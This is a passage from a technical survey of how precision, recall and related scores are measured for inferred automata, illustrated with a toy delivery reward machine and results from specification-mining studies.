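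That is too strong, because errors often come from combinations of transitions. The traces *abd* and *bad* together use all five transitions of the loose machine that can lead to a reward. A sample with ten copies of each would satisfy the stopping rule and give the machine a precision of 1, although the machine also rewards *ad* and *bd*. Such a sample is unlikely, but the rule allows it.

Lo and Khoo address this limitation with a second algorithm. It lists all paths through the automaton that use no transition more than a set number of times, and samples until each path has appeared $N$ times or the total reaches the cap. With a limit of one use per transition, the loose machine has ten such paths. Four of them give the wrong traces *ad*, *bd*, *aad* and *bbd*, so a sample that covers every path must contain these errors. However, the number of paths grows quickly with the size of the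 automaton, and Lo and Khoo prefer the simpler rule for measuring accuracy because it keeps the amount of computation manageable.

For a small automaton, the simpler rule can also stop very early. With $q = 1/3$, it usually ends after 20 to 30 traces on the loose machine, which is too few for a reliable estimate. If the true share of correct traces under the walk is $P$, the share in a sample of $m$ independent traces varies around $P$ with a standard error of

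$$\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{m}}.$$

The standard error is largest at $P = 0.5$. The margin at 99% confidence is about 2.58 standard errors, which at $P = 0.5$ is ±26 percentage points for 24 traces, ±4 points for 1,000 and ±1.3 points for 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many traces.

A different calculation applies when the two models agree on every sampled trace. Suppose they actually disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the traces that the walk produces. The probability that $m$ independent traces all miss the disagreement is then less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To make this no greater than $\delta$, it is enough to have

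$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the test requires 300 traces. If two models disagree on more than 1% of traces, the probability that they agree on 300 in a row is below 5%. The number of traces does not depend on the size of the automata, so the test needs very little computation.

The guarantee applies only to a machine that the learner fixed before the test. If the learner proposes one machine after another until one passes, each attempt is another chance for a bad machine to pass by luck. If it may propose up to 20 machines, each test needs $\delta = 0.05/20 = 0.0025$ to keep the overall risk at 5%, and the number of traces per test rises to 600.

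Both the margin and the guarantee hold only for the distribution that produced the traces. Suppose the loose machine's walk delivers with probability 0.001 at each step. Only 0.2% of traces are then wrong, and 300 sampled traces all agree with the intended machine with probability 0.55. The guarantee still holds because 0.2% is less than 1%. But an agent that trains on this machine will soon produce *ad* or *bd* in almost every episode. A later section therefore uses traces sampled from an agent's own policy.

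Test traces drawn only from the intended machine can't show that the loose machine over-generalises, for the same reason that successful runs can't. A test for over-generalisation has to include traces that the reference model rejects.

### Co-emission

Precision and recall ignore how probable the inferred model makes each trace it accepts. Two probabilistic automata can have the same language and still produce its traces with very different frequencies. Lo and Khoo want a miner to recover the frequencies too, because they show which parts of a protocol programs use most. They adopt a measure from the comparison of hidden Markov models, a related kind of probabilistic model. The co-emission probability of two automata $X$ and $Y$ is the probability that they produce the same trace when each generates one independently:

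$$P_{CE}(X,Y) = \sum_{s} P_X(s)\,P_Y(s).$$

The sum runs over the traces that both accept. Since this number is small even when $X$ and $Y$ are identical, Lo and Khoo normalise it:

$$PS(X,Y) = \frac{2\,P_{CE}(X,Y)}{P_{CE}(X,X)+P_{CE}(Y,Y)}.$$

The result is 1 if both automata give every trace the same probability, and 0 if they share no trace. The algorithm computes it without sampling. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of states, one from each automaton, and updates the table by following transitions with the same label in both. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, so the result is approximate if the automata contain loops.

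In the delivery example, the sums can be computed exactly. If every transition that can still lead to a reward is equally likely, the co-emission of the intended and loose machines is $P_{CE} = 1/70$. The co-emission of the intended machine with itself is 1/42 and that of the loose machine with itself is 1/14, so $PS = 0.3$. The strict machine's score is 2/3. These scores rank the machines, but they don't show that the loose one accepts too much and the strict one too little.

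Co-emission can also fall when the inferred language is correct. Two copies of the loose machine, one with $q = 1/3$ and one with $q = 0.8$, accept the same traces, so each has precision and recall of 1 against the other, but their co-emission score is 0.72.

The opposite happened when Lo and Khoo ran the sk-strings miner on a model of the X11 windowing library. A third of the traces from the mined automaton were wrong (precision 0.666, recall 1), but the co-emission score was 0.865. The measure multiplies probabilities, so a few frequent traces dominate the sum, and errors scattered over many rare traces hardly affect it. This is reasonable for studying how people use a library, but dangerous for a reward machine, because an agent can turn a rare trace into its usual behaviour.

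### Labelled test sets

Another approach comes from competitions in automaton learning. The organisers keep a reference automaton secret and publish test traces without their labels. Each entrant's automaton classifies the traces as accepted or rejected, and the score depends on how many it gets right. In the Abbadingo competition, an entry had to classify 99% of a random sample correctly.

Good negative traces are hard to find because random strings of events are usually invalid for obvious reasons. The STAMINA competition, which focused on software-like models, used a more careful procedure. *Testing The Performance Of Minimal Models Trained On Sparse Data* (Pieters, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, describes and examines this procedure.

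The positive traces come from random walks on the reference automaton in which all outgoing transitions are equally likely. Whenever the walk is in an accepting state with $r$ outgoing transitions, it ends there with probability $1/(1+2r)$. The negative traces are edited copies of the positive ones. For each trace, the procedure draws the number of edits from a Poisson distribution with mean 3, then inserts, deletes or replaces events at that many random positions. It discards any result that the reference automaton still accepts.

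Edited traces are harder to reject than random strings because they are nearly valid. Whether they expose a particular error depends on the trace and the edits. Deleting one event from *abd* gives *bd*, *ad* or *ab*, all invalid, and the loose machine wrongly accepts two of them. Deleting one event from *aabbd* exposes no error. The results *abbd* and *aabd* are discarded because they are valid, and the loose machine correctly rejects *aabb*.

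STAMINA scored its entries with a balanced classification rate, which Walkinshaw and Bogdanov define as the mean of recall and specificity (the share of invalid traces that a model rejects). A machine that accepts everything or rejects everything gets 0.5, whatever the mix of positive and negative test traces. In the deletion example, the loose machine has recall 1 on both sets. Its specificity is 1/3 on the edits of *abd*, which gives a balanced rate of 2/3, and 1 on the edits of *aabbd*, which gives a balanced rate of 1.

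Pieters points out that the rule for ending walks can leave part of an automaton untested. In his example, the automaton has a single event and rejects the trace of length ten but accepts all shorter ones. A walk ends with probability 1/3 at each accepting state, so it gets past length ten with probability $(2/3)^{10}$, about 1.7%. A sample of 100 positive traces has a 17% chance of containing none longer than ten.

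He also learned automata from samples produced in this way and tested them on held-out traces. He used 100 traces from each reference automaton, 80 for learning and 20 for testing in each round of cross-validation. In his experiment on alphabet size, 84 learned models had a perfect test score, and 11 of these accepted a different language from the automaton that generated the data.

This is not surprising given the agreement formula, since 20 agreeing traces only rule out disagreement rates above 15% at 95% confidence. The procedure also allows duplicates. When the alphabet has one event, a trace is determined by its length, and the average length in those samples was 2.3, so many test traces must have been copies of training traces.

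Another of his experiments varied the number of accepting states in ten-state automata. The average trace had 20.7 events with two accepting states, 9.6 with five and 5.6 with eight. The same sampling rule thus tests some automata on longer traces than others, so a difference in their scores may not reflect a difference in how well the learner did.

### Conformance test suites

Software testers have a related problem when they want to check whether a program behaves like a model of what it should do but can't see the program's internal states. Methods for this build a set of tests from the model. One is the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed independently in the 1970s. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov use it to produce traces for comparing two automata.

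The W-method builds each test from three parts:

- a trace that leads to a chosen state of the reference model. The set of these traces, one for each state, is the state cover $C$.
- any string of up to $k+1$ events, which tries every transition out of the state. The number $k$ is an upper limit on how many more states the other machine has than the reference model.
- a continuation that helps to identify the state the run has reached. The set $W$ of these continuations must distinguish every pair of states, so that for any two states the reference model accepts at least one continuation after one state and rejects it after the other.

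The complete test set is

$$Y = C\,(\{\epsilon\} \cup \Sigma \cup \dots \cup \Sigma^{k+1})\,W,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the empty string and $\Sigma^{i}$ is the set of all strings of $i$ events. If the two machines are deterministic and have no redundant states, and $k$ is large enough, agreement on every test in $Y$ proves that their languages are identical. No random sample can prove this. A tester usually has to guess $k$, but someone who compares two known automata can count their states.

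For the intended delivery machine, the empty trace, *a*, *b* and *ab* lead to the four states possible before delivery. The continuations *ad* and *bd* distinguish these states. Neither continuation earns the reward from "start", only *bd* does from "coffee", only *ad* does from "mail", and both do from "both". Since the episode ends at the first *d*, only pick-ups can go between the first traces and the continuations. Adding the trace *d*, which tests delivery from the start, gives 19 tests for $k = 0$, of which the intended machine accepts 12.

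Here $k = 0$ is enough, because neither the loose nor the strict machine has more states than the intended one. An evaluator could still choose a larger $k$ to be safe:

| $k$ | Number of tests | Precision of the loose machine | Recall of the strict machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 39 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 79 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

All three test sets detect both faults. But the precision of the loose machine rises with $k$, because the additional tests are longer and most long strings contain both items. The W-method therefore determines whether two languages differ, but its measure of how much they differ is still a weighted score, with weights that now come from the structure of the reference model and the value of $k$.

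The number of tests roughly doubles with each step because there are two kinds of pick-up. In general, each additional state multiplies the number by about the size of the alphabet. The largest automata that Walkinshaw and Bogdanov tested have 135 events, so the middle part of a test can be any of 136 strings if $k = 0$ and any of 18,361 if $k = 1$. The number of tests also grows with the number of states and the size of $W$.

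For a typical software model, a W-method test set contains far more negative traces than positive ones, which affects some measures more than others. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov illustrate this with two miners that learned from the same random traces of the version-control client. One is Cook and Wolf's Markov technique, which looks for the most probable state machine, and the other is evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), described in the previous section.

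| Miner | Precision | Recall | F-measure | Specificity | Balanced rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | 0.948 | 0.529 | 0.679 | 0.997 | 0.763 |
| EDSM | 0.471 | 0.800 | 0.593 | 0.893 | 0.847 |

The Markov model ranks first by F-measure, but the EDSM model ranks first by balanced rate. More than half of the tests that the EDSM model accepts are invalid, but its specificity stays high because it accepts only about a tenth of the invalid tests. The figures imply that the set has roughly eight invalid tests for each valid one. With equal numbers of valid and invalid tests, the same recall and specificity would give the EDSM model a precision of 0.88.

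Walkinshaw and Bogdanov prefer the balanced rate when correct rejections matter as much as correct acceptances. They consider the Markov model more useful for generating tests for later versions of the software, because its tests would be valid, though incomplete. For a reward machine, a precision of 0.471 would be alarming regardless of the balanced rate.

Walkinshaw and Bogdanov also compared the W-method with random sampling. They generated 900 random automata with 20 to 270 states, altered each one by adding or removing states and transitions, and scored the altered version against the original with both methods. Half of the random test traces were valid and half invalid. The random tests tended to give higher F-measures, mainly because recall was higher. They conclude that random samples overstate accuracy, since random walks stay in the parts of an automaton that are easy to reach.

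The evidence shows that random walks miss differences that systematic tests find. The W-method's lower figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth, though, because the true share depends on the weighting. The W-method tests hard-to-reach states as thoroughly as any others, which is useful for finding every fault. Estimating how often a machine will be wrong in use requires weights that reflect that use.

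The same experiment quantifies Walkinshaw and Bogdanov's warning that automata with similar structure need not accept similar languages. Their score for structural similarity was mostly above 0.8, while the language score was spread from 0 to 1. Removing a single transition near the initial state can make an automaton reject most of the traces it previously accepted.

### Reading published scores

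A published precision or recall is hard to interpret without its test design, and the choice of training traces matters too. Lo and Khoo tested sk-strings on randomly generated automata, ten for each size, with at most four outgoing transitions per state:

| States in the reference automaton | Precision of sk-strings | Recall of sk-strings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.292 | 0.998 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
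| 30 | 0.003 | 1.000 |
| 40 | 0.006 | 1.000 |

These figures show over-generalisation, but they overstate how much of each mined automaton is wrong, because one wrong step makes a whole trace wrong. If each step had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 36% of 20-step traces would be correct, but only 0.6% of 100-step traces.

The near-perfect recall is due in large part to the experimental design. The miner learned from random walks on the reference automaton that almost always used every transition at least ten times, and the recall test used fresh walks of the same kind. The training walks therefore covered nearly everything the test could contain.

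Lo and Khoo also added erroneous traces to the training data. When these made up 4%, 8% and 10% of the training traces, the precision of sk-strings was 0.958, 0.925 and 0.901, while recall stayed at 1. Precision fell by almost exactly the share of erroneous traces because the miner learned the errors as valid behaviour. A version that first filtered out unusual traces kept a precision of at least 0.982.

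Le and colleagues found the opposite error in real programs. SpecForge, their tool for combining miners, learned from recorded runs of ten programs that use the 13 library classes. To score it, they generated traces from each automaton until the traces had covered every transition ten times, up to a limit of 10,000 traces of at most 100 events each. This produced the 90.57% precision and 54.58% recall given earlier, and an average F-measure of 64.21%.

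These models mainly under-generalise. Most of the traces they accept are valid, but they reject nearly half of the valid test traces. Precision is higher than recall for 11 of the 13 classes, and is 100% for eight of them. The model of a class that handles digital signatures has 100% precision but only 24.32% recall. The two exceptions over-generalise. SpecForge's model of a stack accepts every valid test trace, but only 54.62% of the traces it generates are valid. Its model of a class that splits text into words has 60.00% precision and 74.15% recall.

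Low recall is expected because the training traces contained only customary call orders, while the recall test covered everything the reference model allows. Recall would probably be even lower against the complete reference models, because Le and colleagues first removed from them all states and transitions that did not occur in the training traces.

CONTRACTOR++, the best of the seven individual miners, had an average F-measure of 56.45%. The 13.75% advantage that Le and colleagues report for SpecForge is a relative improvement, equal to about eight percentage points.

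They also scored some of the same miners on some of the same classes as Krka and colleagues, and the results differ considerably:

| Class and miner | Measure | Krka and colleagues | Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, k-tails with *k* = 1 | precision | 64% | 34% |
| Stack, k-tails with *k* = 1 | recall | 30% | 15% |
| Stack, k-tails with *k* = 2 | precision | 83% | 52% |
| Outgoing email, TEMI with all transitions | recall | 77% | 50% |

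Le and colleagues attribute the differences to their more rigorous way of generating test traces. They also corrected a few mistakes in the reference models, so the test traces may not account for all of the differences. In both studies, k-tails misses most of the valid behaviour of the stack, and a larger *k* improves its precision. But the precision for *k* = 1 is nearly twice as high in one study as in the other, a larger difference than either study found between *k* = 1 and *k* = 2.

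## Counting the traces exactly

The scores in the previous section all came from a finite set of traces produced by a random walk or a test generator. When both automata are known, an evaluator can instead count every trace of a given length that they accept, even if there are billions. Clun and colleagues compute precision and recall from such counts. The result still depends on a simple weighting, in which every trace of a chosen length, or up to a chosen length, counts once.

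### One automaton for each kind of error

The method first builds three automata from the reference model $R$ and the inferred model $H$:

$$A_{TP} = R \cap H, \qquad A_{FP} = \overline{R} \cap H, \qquad A_{FN} = R \cap \overline{H}.$$

The bar denotes the complement, an automaton that accepts exactly the traces the original rejects. If a deterministic automaton has a transition for every event in every state, swapping its accepting and non-accepting states gives the complement. The sign $\cap$ denotes an automaton that runs two machines side by side and accepts a trace if both do. Each of its states is a pair, with one state from each machine.

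For the intended and loose machines, the event *a* leads from the start to the pair (coffee, something), and *b* leads to (mail, something). From either pair, *d* leads to (fail, paid), a false positive. Once the agent has both items, the pair is (both, something), and *d* leads to (paid, paid), a true positive. So $A_{FP}$ accepts one or more pick-ups of a single kind followed by a delivery. No reachable pair has the intended machine in "paid" and the loose machine elsewhere, so $A_{FN}$ accepts nothing.

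If no accepting state of $A_{FP}$ is reachable, we know before any counting that the inferred model does not over-generalise, which random sampling cannot prove. Otherwise, a shortest path to an accepting state gives a shortest wrong trace, here *ad* or *bd*.

### Counting with generating functions

Let $a_n$ be the number of traces of length $n$ that an automaton accepts. A generating function stores all these numbers in one formula:

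$$f(z) = \sum_{n \geq 0} a_n z^n.$$

The variable $z$ is a placeholder whose exponent is the length of a trace and whose coefficient is the number of traces of that length. There are $2^n$ possible traces of length $n$ over two events, so their generating function is $1 + 2z + 4z^2 + \dots = 1/(1-2z)$. The generating function of a regular language is always a quotient of two polynomials, so a finite formula gives the count for every length.

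Clun and colleagues obtain the formula by removing states. They write $z$ on each arrow, or $mz$ if $m$ different events lead from one state to the same next state. To remove a state $s$, they look at each pair of an arrow from $p$ to $s$ and an arrow from $s$ to $q$, and replace the detour with a direct arrow from $p$ to $q$:

$$E(p,q) \;\leftarrow\; E(p,q) + E(p,s)\cdot\frac{1}{1-E(s,s)}\cdot E(s,q).$$

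Multiplication corresponds to one step following another, addition to a choice between two, and the fraction to taking the loop at $s$ any number of times. Because the automaton is deterministic, no trace is counted twice.

In the intended machine, the state "coffee" has a loop $z$, an arrow $z$ from "start" and an arrow $z$ to "both". Removing it puts $z^2/(1-z)$ on the arrow from "start" to "both". Removing "mail" adds the same again, which makes $2z^2/(1-z)$. The state "both" has a loop $2z$ and an arrow $z$ to "paid", so removing it leaves

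$$f_{\text{intended}}(z) = \frac{2z^3}{(1-z)(1-2z)} = 2z^3 + 6z^4 + 14z^5 + 30z^6 + \dots$$

Multiplying out the denominator gives $1 - 3z + 2z^2$, so the coefficients satisfy $a_n = 3a_{n-1} - 2a_{n-2}$ for $n \geq 4$, with $a_2 = 0$ and $a_3 = 2$. The general formula is $a_n = 2^{n-1} - 2$ for $n \geq 2$. Counting directly gives the same formula, since there are $2^{n-1}$ strings of $n-1$ pick-ups and two of them contain only one kind of item.

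The same steps give the generating function $2z^2/(1-2z)$ for the loose machine, so it accepts $2^{n-1}$ traces of each length $n \ge 2$. Its false positives have the generating function $2z^2/(1-z)$, so two of the traces it accepts at each of these lengths are wrong. The strict machine has the generating function $z^3/((1-z)(1-2z))$, so it accepts exactly half as many traces of each length as the intended machine.

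### One score per length, or one score up to a length

Write $tp_n$, $fp_n$ and $fn_n$ for the numbers of traces of length $n$ that the three automata accept. Clun and colleagues define two kinds of score. The single-length score uses only the traces of length $n$:

$$\text{precision}_{=n} = \frac{tp_n}{tp_n + fp_n}, \qquad \text{recall}_{=n} = \frac{tp_n}{tp_n + fn_n}.$$

The cumulative score adds up the counts for all lengths from 0 to $n$ before it divides:

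$$\text{precision}_{\leq n} = \frac{\sum_{i \leq n} tp_i}{\sum_{i \leq n} (tp_i + fp_i)}, \qquad \text{recall}_{\leq n} = \frac{\sum_{i \leq n} tp_i}{\sum_{i \leq n} (tp_i + fn_i)}.$$

For the loose machine, they give:

| Length $n$ | Intended machine accepts | Loose machine accepts | Precision at length $n$ | Precision up to length $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
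| 4 | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 14 | 16 | 0.875 | 22/30 = 0.73 |
| 10 | 510 | 512 | 0.996 | 0.98 |

Both columns tend to 1. The loose machine accepts infinitely many invalid traces, but only two at each length, while the number of valid ones doubles with each added event. The strict machine's recall is 0.5, both at every length from 3 and cumulatively, because it accepts exactly the valid traces that start with *a*.

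The perfect merge from the section on state merging accepts *bad* and every trace with one or more *a*'s followed by *bd*. Its recall is 1 at length 3, where the only valid traces are *abd* and *bad*, and falls to 1/6 at length 4 and 1/14 at length 5. It then tends to 0, because the merged machine accepts one trace at each length above 3, while the number the intended machine accepts roughly doubles with each added symbol. The earlier section's cumulative recall of 4/22 covers lengths 3 to 5, and it also falls as longer traces are included.

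Clun and colleagues call their scores unbiased because all traces within the bound have the same weight. But equal weighting is itself a choice, and it heavily favours long traces in a cumulative score. Of the 30 traces that the loose machine accepts up to length 5, 16 have length 5. With an alphabet of 21 events, the average in their reference models, about 95% of strings up to length 15 have length exactly 15. A cumulative score is therefore often close to the score for its maximum length alone.

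Single-length scores avoid this, and an evaluator can later combine them with other weights. Suppose that 60% of the runs that the loose machine rewards have three events and 40% have five, and that all accepted traces of the same length are equally likely. Its precision in use is then $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.875 = 0.65$. Without such information, Clun and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve, for lengths up to at least the number of states in the largest automaton.

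Letting $n$ go to infinity removes the need to choose a length, but the limit may not exist, as with the first section's two languages that agree only on even lengths. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026), which studies learners that must produce strings of an unknown language, therefore defines upper and lower versions of both precision and recall. Lower recall is more useful because it holds as a guarantee. *Regular Language Distance and Entropy* instead uses a Cesàro limit, which averages over lengths before taking the limit, and proves that the resulting distance is always well defined. For the two languages above, the averaged share is one half. Even a well-defined limit can be uninformative, because the loose machine's precision tends to 1 while the trace *ad* still earns a reward.

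### What exact counting found on 82 inferred models

Clun and colleagues collected 41 reference models from earlier work on specification mining. Pradel and colleagues derived 32 of them from the documentation of Java's standard classes, and the other nine model the libraries used by Krka and colleagues. For each reference model, Clun and colleagues generated random walks that stopped with probability 0.1 at each accepting state, until they had at least 100 traces and at least four visits to every state. They ran both k-tails (*k* = 2) and MINT on each set of traces and obtained 82 inferred models. The reference models average 9.2 states, and the inferred models average 349.

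The computation finished within two days for 61 of the 82 models. Clun and colleagues then varied the length bound of the cumulative scores from 0 to 200. Precision ranged from 0 to 1 for 20 of the 61 models, and recall did so for 54. For most of these models, one could therefore report almost any recall by choosing the bound.

The most common pattern was that of the perfect merge, where recall is 1 on the shortest traces and then falls to 0. Recall tended to 0 for 55 of the 61 models, and precision tended to 0 for 45. Precision settled strictly between 0 and 1 in only three cases, and recall in two.

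One wrong step makes a whole trace wrong, so an error that can occur at any step makes nearly all traces wrong once they are long enough. The strict machine avoids this because its error can only occur at the first event.

The precision of the MINT model inferred for Java's URL class starts at 0, rises to 47.5% at trace length 10, and falls back to 0. Length 10 was the most common among the training traces. The inferred model has 718 states, while the reference model has five. Clun and colleagues suggest that MINT found no good generalisation, so the model is accurate only on traces of about the length it was trained on.

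They also repeated the experiment for k-tails with larger values of *k*, which gives exact figures for the trade-off described earlier. With *k* = 8, average precision was 1 at every length, but recall was below 0.01 for all lengths above 7. With *k* = 2, precision varied between 1 and 0.28, and recall levelled off at about 0.012. Reducing *k* greatly lowered precision at some lengths and barely raised recall. Each model learned from little more than 100 random traces, so the figures don't apply to miners with more data.

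### How far sampled scores were from the counts

The same models allow a direct test of trace similarity, which scores traces from random walks on the two models. Clun and colleagues ran it with at least 100,000 traces for each score, so chance should matter little. They changed only the probability that the walk stops when it reaches an accepting state:

| Stopping probability | Average length of a trace |
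|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 11.3 |
| 0.02 | 49.5 |

Between the first and last settings, precision changed by 36 percentage points on average and recall by 52. Even going from 0.1 to 0.02 changed precision by 19 points and recall by 15. Papers on specification mining report differences of this size between competing algorithms.

In one example from the study, the reference model of Java's class for digital signatures requires the event *a*, then *b*, then any events from a set of five. The model that MINT inferred from 100 traces also starts with *a*, but allows any of the five events in second place. Exactly one in five of the traces it accepts at each length from 2 upwards is correct. It also correctly accepts the empty trace. A walk that always stops at the first opportunity produces only that trace and gives a precision of 1, while a walk that rarely stops gives about 0.2.

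A walk can also favour some traces over others of the same length. One example is a random walk on the intended machine that gives equal chances to all events that can still lead to a reward. The walk has two options at each step until it has both items, and three afterwards. The trace *aabd*, which collects the second item late, therefore has probability 1/24, but *abbd* has only 1/36. With the perfect merge, the only ten-event trace the merged machine accepts is eight *a*'s followed by *bd*, so counting gives a recall of 1/510, or 0.002. The expected share of the walk's ten-event traces that the merged machine accepts is about 0.019, more than nine times as high.

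Clun and colleagues found a case of this in their data. A 2-tails model of a Java class that splits text into words accepts about 30% of the valid traces at every length above 20. Trace similarity, restricted to long traces of equal length, put this share at about 80%. More sampling would not have corrected the estimate, because the walk converges to the wrong share.

The W-method finished on only 2 of the 82 models, because each additional state multiplies the number of tests and the two machines differed by 247 states on average. Clun and colleagues also constructed two faulty models for which the W-method ranks the worse one higher. Both models reject some valid traces and accept no invalid ones. Up to length 10, the first wrongly rejects 11 traces and the second 64, and the first has fewer errors at every length. The W-method still gives the first a recall of 96% and the second 98%, because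 a single test can represent a small class of errors or a large one.

To check their results, Clun and colleagues generated strings of a fixed length by drawing each event uniformly from the alphabet, and kept those that the relevant model accepted until they had 1,000. The resulting estimates agreed with the exact counts to within half a percentage point on average. The method works only for short traces, because as length grows, both models reject almost every random string.

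### Counting step by step, and sampling from the counts

Exact counting was also slow for some models. It took less than a minute on half of the 82 models but did not finish on 21, the smallest of which had only 68 states. The largest model it finished had 1,465 states and took under three hours. The time depended less on the number of states than on how deeply the loops were nested, because each removed loop makes the fractions more complicated. Trace similarity took 168 seconds on average and always finished.

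Counts up to a fixed length don't need generating functions, however. Clun and colleagues mention dynamic programming as an alternative, which fills in a table of how many ways each state has to reach a reward in exactly $m$ more events. For the intended machine, the table starts as follows:

| Events left | start | coffee, or mail | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
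| 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

Each entry is a sum over the events possible in that state, where each event contributes the entry one row up for the state it leads to. For example, from "coffee" with four events left, *a* leads to "coffee" and *b* to "both", each with three left, so the entry is 3 + 4 = 7. The "start" column gives the same counts as the generating function.

The number of additions is roughly the number of states times the number of events times the maximum length. The largest inferred model in the study had about 2,060 states and the largest reference model 41, so running them side by side gives at most about 84,000 pairs of states. With 21 events and a maximum length of 200, that is about 350 million additions of large integers, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The failures at two days therefore seem to come from the algebra with fractions rather than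 the counting. Generating functions are useful if someone needs counts for very long traces or wants to study the limit.

The same table can also be used to sample traces without the distortions of a random walk. To draw one of the 14 valid five-event traces uniformly, a sampler first chooses *a* or *b* with equal probability, since seven traces begin with each. After *a*, it chooses *b* with probability 4/7 and *a* with probability 3/7, in proportion to the entries for the next states, and it continues in this way. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) also scores its learner on uniform samples, though it draws them by a different procedure. It takes 1,000 strings from the learned language and 1,000 from the target, within a fixed range of lengths, and checks each sample against the other language. This estimates the cumulative score over that range to within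 about four points, at 99% confidence.

### Measuring an infinite language by its growth

Counting always requires a maximum length or a list of lengths. Polyvyanyy and colleagues looked for a single number that applies to the whole language, even if it is infinite. They start from the properties that such a number, a measure $m$, must have. The empty language has measure 0, and if one language is contained in another and is not equal to it, its measure is strictly smaller. Precision and recall then become quotients:

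$$\text{precision}_m = \frac{m(L(R) \cap L(H))}{m(L(H))}, \qquad \text{recall}_m = \frac{m(L(R) \cap L(H))}{m(L(R))}.$$

These two properties are enough to make the quotients behave sensibly. If an inferred model accepts everything the reference accepts, accepting any additional trace lowers its precision. If it accepts only valid traces, accepting any additional valid trace raises its recall. Precision is 1 only if there are no false positives, and both scores are 1 only if the languages are identical.

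The number of traces is a measure of this kind as long as the languages are finite. For infinite languages it fails, because adding a trace to infinitely many leaves the number unchanged. An obvious substitute is how fast the number of traces grows with their length. The topological entropy of a language is

$$\text{ent}(L) = \limsup_{n \to \infty} \frac{\log a_n}{n},$$

where $a_n$ is again the number of traces of length $n$. If that number doubles with every event, the entropy is 1 in base 2.

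Entropy is defined for infinite languages, but it doesn't always increase when a language gains traces. The intended, loose and strict machines accept $2^{n-1}-2$, $2^{n-1}$ and $2^{n-2}-1$ traces of length $n$, respectively. For large $n$, each count roughly doubles when $n$ increases by one, so all three machines have entropy 1. A ratio of entropies would therefore give the loose machine perfect precision and the strict machine perfect recall.

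### The short-circuit construction

Polyvyanyy and colleagues solve this by changing the language before measuring it. They add an event $\chi$ that leads from every accepting state back to the initial state. The new automaton accepts any series of traces from the old language, separated by $\chi$. In the delivery example, this corresponds to an agent that starts a new episode every time it earns the reward, and the measure is how fast the number of possible event sequences grows over many episodes.

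To calculate the growth rate, write down a matrix that gives the number of events leading from each state to each other state. For the loose machine, with the states in the order "start", "something", "paid", it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising the matrix to the power $n$ gives the number of paths of $n$ events between any two states, and for large $n$ the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ determines how fast these numbers grow. Every state in the short-circuited automaton is reachable from every other, so the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that $\lambda$ is real and positive. Here it is the real solution of $\lambda^3 - 2\lambda^2 - 2 = 0$, about 2.359. The logarithm of $\lambda$ is the entropy of the short-circuited language. Polyvyanyy and colleagues use $\lambda$ itself in the quotients, so that the result doesn't depend on the base of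 the logarithm.

Why does this measure increase strictly when the original growth rate doesn't? A long run consists of blocks, each a trace $t$ followed by $\chi$, so a block has $|t|+1$ events, where $|t|$ is the length of the trace. The number of runs with $N$ events in total is the sum, over all possible first blocks, of the number of ways to fill the remaining $N - |t| - 1$ events. If that number grows like $\lambda^N$, dividing by $\lambda^N$ gives

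$$\sum_{t \in L} \lambda^{-(|t|+1)} = 1.$$

Adding a trace to the language adds a positive term to the left side, so $\lambda$ has to rise to bring the sum back to 1.

In their published proof, Polyvyanyy and colleagues instead show that the larger language has more sequences than the smaller one at infinitely many lengths, and conclude that its growth rate is higher. That step needs more support, because the loose machine accepts more traces than the intended one at every length but has the same growth rate. The equation above provides that support, so their result holds.

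### What the eigenvalues say about the delivery machines

The equation also makes the eigenvalues easy to compute, because its left side is $z$ times the generating function, evaluated at $z = 1/\lambda$. The equation becomes $\lambda^2(\lambda-1)(\lambda-2) = 2$ for the intended machine and $\lambda^2(\lambda-1)(\lambda-2) = 1$ for the strict machine.

| Machine | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Loose | 2.359 |
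| Intended | 2.294 |
| Strict | 2.179 |

The loose machine accepts everything the intended one accepts, so its precision is 2.294/2.359 = 0.97. The strict machine's recall is 2.179/2.294 = 0.95. Both scores are below 1, as they should be, but they are still high, even though the strict machine rejects half of all valid deliveries.

The scale leaves little room for worse machines. For example, one such machine rewards every delivery, even if the agent has picked up nothing, and another accepts only the trace *abd*.

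| Machine | Score | Counted up to length 5 | Eigenvalue quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | precision | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Rewards every delivery | precision | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Strict | recall | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Perfect merge | recall | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Accepts only *abd* | recall | 0.05 | 0.44 |

As long as the episode ends at the first delivery, no machine can be more permissive than the one that rewards every delivery, so any machine that accepts all valid traces has a precision of at least 0.95, however bad it is. A machine that accepts only one trace out of infinitely many has a recall of 0.44. The lowest possible precision depends on the task. In the login example of Polyvyanyy and colleagues, a model that allows any sequence built from five of the six events scores 0.23 against one of their specifications. A value of 0.9 can therefore be poor in one setting and very good in another.

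Polyvyanyy and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between two values has no particular meaning, and that nobody has established which values indicate a precise model. The guarantee covers only the order of the scores, and only when one language contains the other. If two inferred models make different mistakes, their order depends on how the eigenvalue weights those mistakes.

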